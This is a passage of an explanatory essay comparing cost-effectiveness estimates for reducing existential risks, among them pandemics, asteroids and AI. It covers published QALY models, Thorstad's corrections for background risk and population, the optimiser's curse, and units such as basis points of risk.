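QALYs are also useful for comparing disasters of different severity. Suppose a second $100 million project lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 10% of people by one in 100,000. It gains

1/100,000 × 800 million × 30 = 240,000 QALYs

which is the same as the project against extinction. If future generations count, though, the two may be far from equal. Say that 100 billion more people would otherwise be born and live for 70 QALYs each. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so the first project gains another 7 million QALYs and becomes about 30 times as valuable as before. If the population soon recovered from the smaller disaster, the second project would gain almost nothing extra.

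Recovery isn't certain. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) compares three models of family size after a disaster. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, so they have more children until the population recovers. If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have as many children as they would have had without the disaster, and a 10% drop in population is permanent. The second project then also prevents the loss of a tenth of all future lives, and the two projects are equal again.

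In the third model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents weigh income against time. A disaster that kills workers but spares machines raises wages. Higher wages make children more affordable, but they also increase the income parents lose when they take time off work to raise them. With standard inputs, Alexandrie and Eden find that populations partly recover from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow over time. The 10% disaster is just below that threshold, so preventing it would be worth somewhat less than preventing extinction, but not 30 times less.

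They then assume that governments already spend on each risk until the last dollar saves the same number of current lives everywhere. A small donor who cares about future people should in that case rank risks by

share of population lost in the long run ÷ share lost at first

This is 1 for extinction. In the Barro–Becker model it is highest for disasters that kill about 35% of people, so preventing these would be a better target than preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden warn against drawing strong conclusions from their choice of inputs. If the same disaster also destroyed the same proportion of capital, as a nuclear war might, wages wouldn't change and the economic models would predict a permanent proportional loss.

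Leaving out future people hardly affects the choice between cooperation and research on AI if both aim to prevent extinction. It matters more for pandemics, where a better vaccine platform could help in outbreaks of any size, while an agreement might cover only the few experiments that could produce the worst viruses. If populations reliably recover from smaller outbreaks, a funder who counts future people should give the agreement more weight than present-day QALYs suggest. Otherwise, present-day QALYs are a fairly good guide.

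### What the published estimates cover

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a life-year through better biosecurity as

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N the number of catastrophes expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the spending removes. They considered raising every country's human and animal health systems to minimum international standards, which they thought would cost about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank expected this to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. For extinction they assumed only 1%, since an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would probably design the disease to defeat medical countermeasures. They put L at roughly 10^16 life-years, based on 10 billion people at a time for 1.6 million years.

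They estimated N, the probability of extinction, in three ways. A survey at a 2008 conference gave a 0.05% chance of extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100 and a 2% chance from an engineered one, which implies a cost of 12.5 cents to $5 per life-year. Estimates of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous viruses implied $31 to $1,600 per life-year, and extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks implied $18 to $50. With a discount rate of 5% a year, which gives little weight to distant generations, the survey-based cost rises to between $1,300 and $52,000, and the cost under the other two methods rises to at least $190,000.

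Millett and Snyder-Beattie also recommended strengthening the norm against biological weapons, but they didn't estimate how much a larger office for the Biological Weapons Convention would reduce the risk. Their model does give the reduction needed to match the health programme's cost-effectiveness. An office with a budget of $100 million a year would cost $10 billion over a century, a twenty-fifth as much as the health programme, so it would have to remove 0.04% of the risk. N and L cancel, so this holds whichever of the three risk estimates is right.

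*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) counted only people alive at the time. Lewis assumed that 7.6 billion people had an average of 32.5 years left to live, that the risk of extinction over the century was 1%, and that an unspecified "project X" costing $1 billion a year would remove 1% of that risk. His average result was $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That compares well with health care in rich countries, but not with the best global health charities.

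The average cost per life-year may make the project look worse than it should. Lewis expected $1 billion to save about 330,000 life-years, or one for every $3,000. The average is higher probably because it was taken over the cost per life-year in each simulated case, which gives a lot of weight to cases where the project achieves little. A funder who wants to save as many life-years as possible should instead divide the cost by the expected number of life-years saved.

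The asteroid estimate uses better data on the danger itself. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimated the value of NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had spent $71 million by 2012 to find large asteroids near Earth. They put the chance of an asteroid at least 10 km wide hitting Earth in a century at 1 in 1.5 million. They assumed that an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and that advance warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. If 10^24 people could live in the future, each $100 saved about 500 million lives in expectation. If the number is 10^14, based on humanity staying on Earth and lasting as long as a typical mammal species, each $100 saved 0.05 lives in expectation.

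In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses dollars instead of QALYs. In his central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within a decade, money could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Valuing a life at $10 million, he finds it worth spending 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of them.

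The case for spending depends on how effectively it reduces risk. If mitigation were a fifth as effective as in Jones's central case, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8% to zero. The model also has a single representative person deciding for everyone, so free riding between countries can't occur. It can therefore help estimate how much risk reduction the world should buy, but it can't be used to value the work of getting countries to share the cost.

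A calculator from 2026 estimates the value of one more early-career AI safety researcher. By default, it uses a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe, cuts that risk by 5% for each doubling of research effort, and counts only 30% of the researcher's work as adding to what the field would have done anyway. If about 90 billion present and future people are at stake, a career of less than four years before advanced AI arrives is worth as much as giving about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. This does estimate what the next researcher adds, but the 5% and the 30% are both guesses.

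*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) estimates the cost-effectiveness of technical AI safety from the field as a whole. It assumes that the whole AI safety community reduces risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and that 300 to 10,000 people each work for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. The resulting estimate is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk averted, a nearly 700-fold range. NunoSempere wrote this some years before posting it, so the figures may not fit the present field.

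The table converts these estimates to the same unit where possible.

| Estimate | Work | Fall in risk per $1 billion | Source of the assumed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | Better health systems | 2 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million | Their assumption of 1% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research accidents and misuse | Better health systems | 6 in 100 billion to 3 in a billion | Their assumption of 1% |
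| Lewis | Unspecified project | About 1 in a million | The same 1%, borrowed |
| Greaves and MacAskill, past | Asteroid detection up to 2012 | About 5 in a billion | Assumed benefit of warning |
| Greaves and MacAskill, future | Finding the remaining large asteroids | About 3 in a trillion | Assumed benefit of warning |
| NunoSempere | Technical AI safety | 8 in 100,000 to 5.6 in 100 | Guess about the whole field |

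The top of the last range can't be right for a real $1 billion grant, because it is a fall of 5.6 percentage points, more than the 2% NunoSempere allows for everything the community has achieved. The table also doesn't rank the risks fairly, since the estimates are based on different assumptions about how dangerous the world is.

None of these estimates covers work on agreements between countries. The closest, *Shallow Report on Asteroids* (Tan, 2022), estimates that lobbying for asteroid defence averts 1,352 DALYs per $100,000, or one for about $74. (A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is roughly a year of healthy life lost.) Tan expected a poor result but found lobbying about twice as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity. However, a campaign for asteroid defence can succeed by persuading one government to pay for it, so the estimate is a poor guide to AI diplomacy, where two rivals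 have to accept limits.

### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that many calculations greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but disputes how many future lives a project can be expected to save.

The first correction concerns the difference between cumulative risk, which covers the whole future, and period risk, which covers a single century. If the risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over n centuries is

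1 − (1 − r)^n

Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, if 10^16 people could live over the next billion years. This assumes that a project that lowers the risk by that much gives humanity an extra 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for ten million centuries. Humanity would need to keep the risk below about 2 in a million in every century to have even that chance. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A project today may lower this century's risk, but it is unlikely to control the risk over the next ten million centuries.

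The second correction is for background risk, since someone who survives an engineered pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. If total risk is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more full centuries on average, however long the Earth stays habitable. With 10 billion people alive at a time, preventing extinction this century then saves about 5 × 10^12 life-years (including this century's), compared with the 10^16 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used.

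The following table applies both corrections to their results. The middle cost column assumes the spending lowers biological risk by 1% in every future century, and the last column assumes it does so only in this century.

| Basis for the risk of a pandemic | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk per century | With the benefit limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $250–$10,000 |
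| Research accidents and misuse | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $62,500–$3.1 million |
| Past wars and attacks | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $36,000–$100,000 |

Thorstad's own upper figures in the survey row, $200 and $1,000, are ten times too low because he entered the lowest survey estimate as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. He compares his costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. After both corrections, every figure in the table is above $100.

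A lower background risk makes the corrections much smaller. Thorstad mentions the hypothesis that humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and permanently low risk afterwards. If that is true, surviving this century could still secure an enormous future. Cooperation and technical research might help bring about this fall in risk, in which case treating future risk as fixed would understate the value of both.

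The third correction is for population dynamics. Estimates of future lives often assume that the population will stay near the most that the Earth can support, but birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have 1.66 children on average and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 30 billion future lives of 70 QALYs each, the QALYs lost to extinction would be about ten times the number we get by counting only present people. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the one that 10^16 future lives would give. Birth rates could recover, and nobody can forecast them for thousands of years.

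Correcting for background risk and population size changes the value of everything that prevents extinction this century. If a treaty campaign and an alignment programme reduce this century's extinction risk equally for the same money, they remain equally valuable after these corrections. The corrections do matter for comparing extinction with smaller disasters, and they may show that bed nets would be better than both programmes.

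Duration is different, because the effects of one kind of work may last longer. Suppose an alignment method lowered risk by the same small amount in every future century, while a treaty did so for one century and then collapsed. With a constant background risk of 20% per century, the method would be worth about five times as much as the treaty. With a background risk of 1%, it would be worth about 100 times as much, because humanity would probably survive long enough to benefit. The treaty would be worth more if it created a lasting institution and the method stopped working on newer systems.

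Thorstad's distinction between cumulative and period risk can change how the two kinds of work rank, and background risk affects the size of the gap between them. A funder should ask how long each benefit will last before adding any QALYs for future generations.

### How wrong the fall in probability can be

The estimates above are weakest on how much a project lowers the risk. A common error is to assume the next project will be as effective as past work was on average. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this error for asteroids. Astronomers have now found most of the large ones, so the remaining chance of an impact this century is 1 in 150 million, and finding the rest would cost up to $1.2 billion. If there are 10^24 future lives, the next $100 would save about 300,000 of them, while the average $100 spent up to 2012 saved about 1,700 times as many.

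The difference between average and marginal value can reverse a decision. With 10^14 future lives, the average $100 spent on past detection saved 0.05 lives, twice as many as $100 spent on bed nets. The next $100 would save only 0.00003, about 1/800 as many as bed nets would. NunoSempere's estimate for AI safety is also an average over the whole field, so it may greatly overstate what the next researcher would add if the early work was the most useful. The calculator avoids this problem by assuming a fixed gain per doubling, but only if returns follow that curve.

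The second problem is that authors often have to guess the effect, and others then reuse the guess. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a 1% cut in the risk, which Lewis then used for project X and Greaves and MacAskill used in their biosecurity estimate. Their three positive results are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem, because all three would be wrong if health spending removed only 0.01% of the risk.

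Multiplying the guesses can also introduce mistakes. The 5% benefit of asteroid warning is a placeholder from Newberry (2021), *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*. For future detection, though, Newberry treats 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction and assumes that finding the asteroids would remove nearly all of it. With 10^14 future lives, the cost is $1,800 per life. Greaves and MacAskill treat 1 in 150 million as the chance of an impact and multiply it by 1% and then 5%, which implies $3.6 million per life. The two results differ by a factor of 2,000, even though the budget, the asteroids and the number of future lives are the same.

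A third error arises even when every estimate is unbiased. If a funder compares many noisy estimates and picks the highest, that estimate will tend to be too high. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten projects are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by a random factor, which is less than ten about two thirds of the time. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 35 times too high. With only two projects, the higher estimate will typically be almost four times too high.

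The remedy is to move a surprising estimate towards what similar projects usually achieve, and to move it further when it is less reliable. Suppose the true values of such projects mostly lie within a factor of three of the typical one, and a new project is estimated to be 100 times as good as the typical one. If the estimate is usually accurate to within a factor of three, the best guess is that the project is ten times as good. If it is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the best guess falls to a little over twice as good. A funder who compares a treaty campaign with a research programme should therefore correct both figures before ranking them, and the two corrections may not be equal.

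The remaining uncertainty can easily leave the ranking open. Suppose the central estimate is that $100 million lowers AI risk by 2 in a million through cooperation work and by 1 in a million through technical research. Each estimate could be 100 times too high or too low:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 2 in 100 million | 2 in a million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Technical research | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

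If these are 90% ranges, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, cooperation has about a 57% chance of being the better choice. If its central estimate were ten times that of research, the chance would rise to only 72%. To be 95% confident that cooperation is better, the funder would need its central estimate to be nearly 700 times that of research.

A funder who isn't confident could still back the option with the higher expected value, but with ranges this wide, expected value depends mostly on the upper end. In the example, the expected value of each kind of work is about 50 times its central estimate. Widening the range from 100-fold to 200-fold in each direction for research alone would give research the higher expected value despite its lower central estimate, and hardly anyone could defend choosing one of those ranges over the other.

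The two estimates share some of their uncertainty. Nobody knows whether the risk from AI is 1% or 10%, so the absolute effect of each project is uncertain by a factor of ten. But if each project removes a fixed share of the risk, the total risk cancels when we compare them, as QALYs do. A funder can therefore make progress by estimating only the shares.

The remaining estimates differ between the two kinds of work. For cooperation, the funder has to estimate how much the project raises the chance of an agreement and what share of the risk the agreement would remove, which Ohl guessed was 1 in 20. For research, the funder has to estimate how likely the project is to produce a method that works and how many dangerous developers would use it. Past treaty campaigns and records of which safety methods companies adopt could inform some of these estimates, but more precise life expectancy figures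 would not.

### Other units

If QALYs cancel, a funder may as well compare the two kinds of work in percentage points of existential risk. NunoSempere uses basis points, each equal to 0.01 percentage points. The project behind the $417 QALY at the start of this section lowers risk by one in a million for $100 million, so it costs $10 billion per basis point. That is a problem because NunoSempere suggests an upper limit of about $3 billion per basis point for a reasonable project, though with a wide range of $400 million to $23 billion. A project that cost about $5.4 million or less per basis point would be an excellent buy, because at that price the money available for reducing existential risk would be enough to remove all of it.

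Both verdicts on the project can be true. As NunoSempere explains, the price someone would pay if there were no alternative is different from the price they should pay when cheaper options exist. At $417 per QALY, the project is good value compared with most health care, but it is a poor use of money set aside for existential risk if another project lowers the same risk at a tenth of the cost.

Percentage points have their own drawbacks. They don't include the benefit of preventing a disaster that would kill half of humanity unless that disaster also threatens the long-run future. They are also easy to confuse with relative reductions. Estimates should include the period covered, since a fall in this year's risk isn't the same as a fall over the century.

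Quality-adjusted research years are easier to observe. The 2026 calculator counts a researcher's first two years as 0.3 of an average year each, the next two as 0.7 and later ones as 0.8. These weights are based on how unevenly academics at Norwegian universities publish. A career of 3.6 years comes to about 1.7 quality-adjusted years, out of roughly 15,000 for the field. This is a sensible way to compare a training programme with hiring experienced staff if publication counts are a fair guide to useful safety work.

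The unit doesn't extend easily to diplomacy. NunoSempere suggests that evaluators could also count quality-adjusted policy engagements, but someone would then have to decide how many engagements equal a research year. A meeting that gets a government to accept inspections could be worth more than a decade of ordinary research, while most meetings probably change nothing. Asking several experts to compare specific pairs, such as a year of work on chip monitoring and a year spent drafting incident rules, would show how far they disagree. Their answers would still be guesses about how much each year of work lowers the risk.
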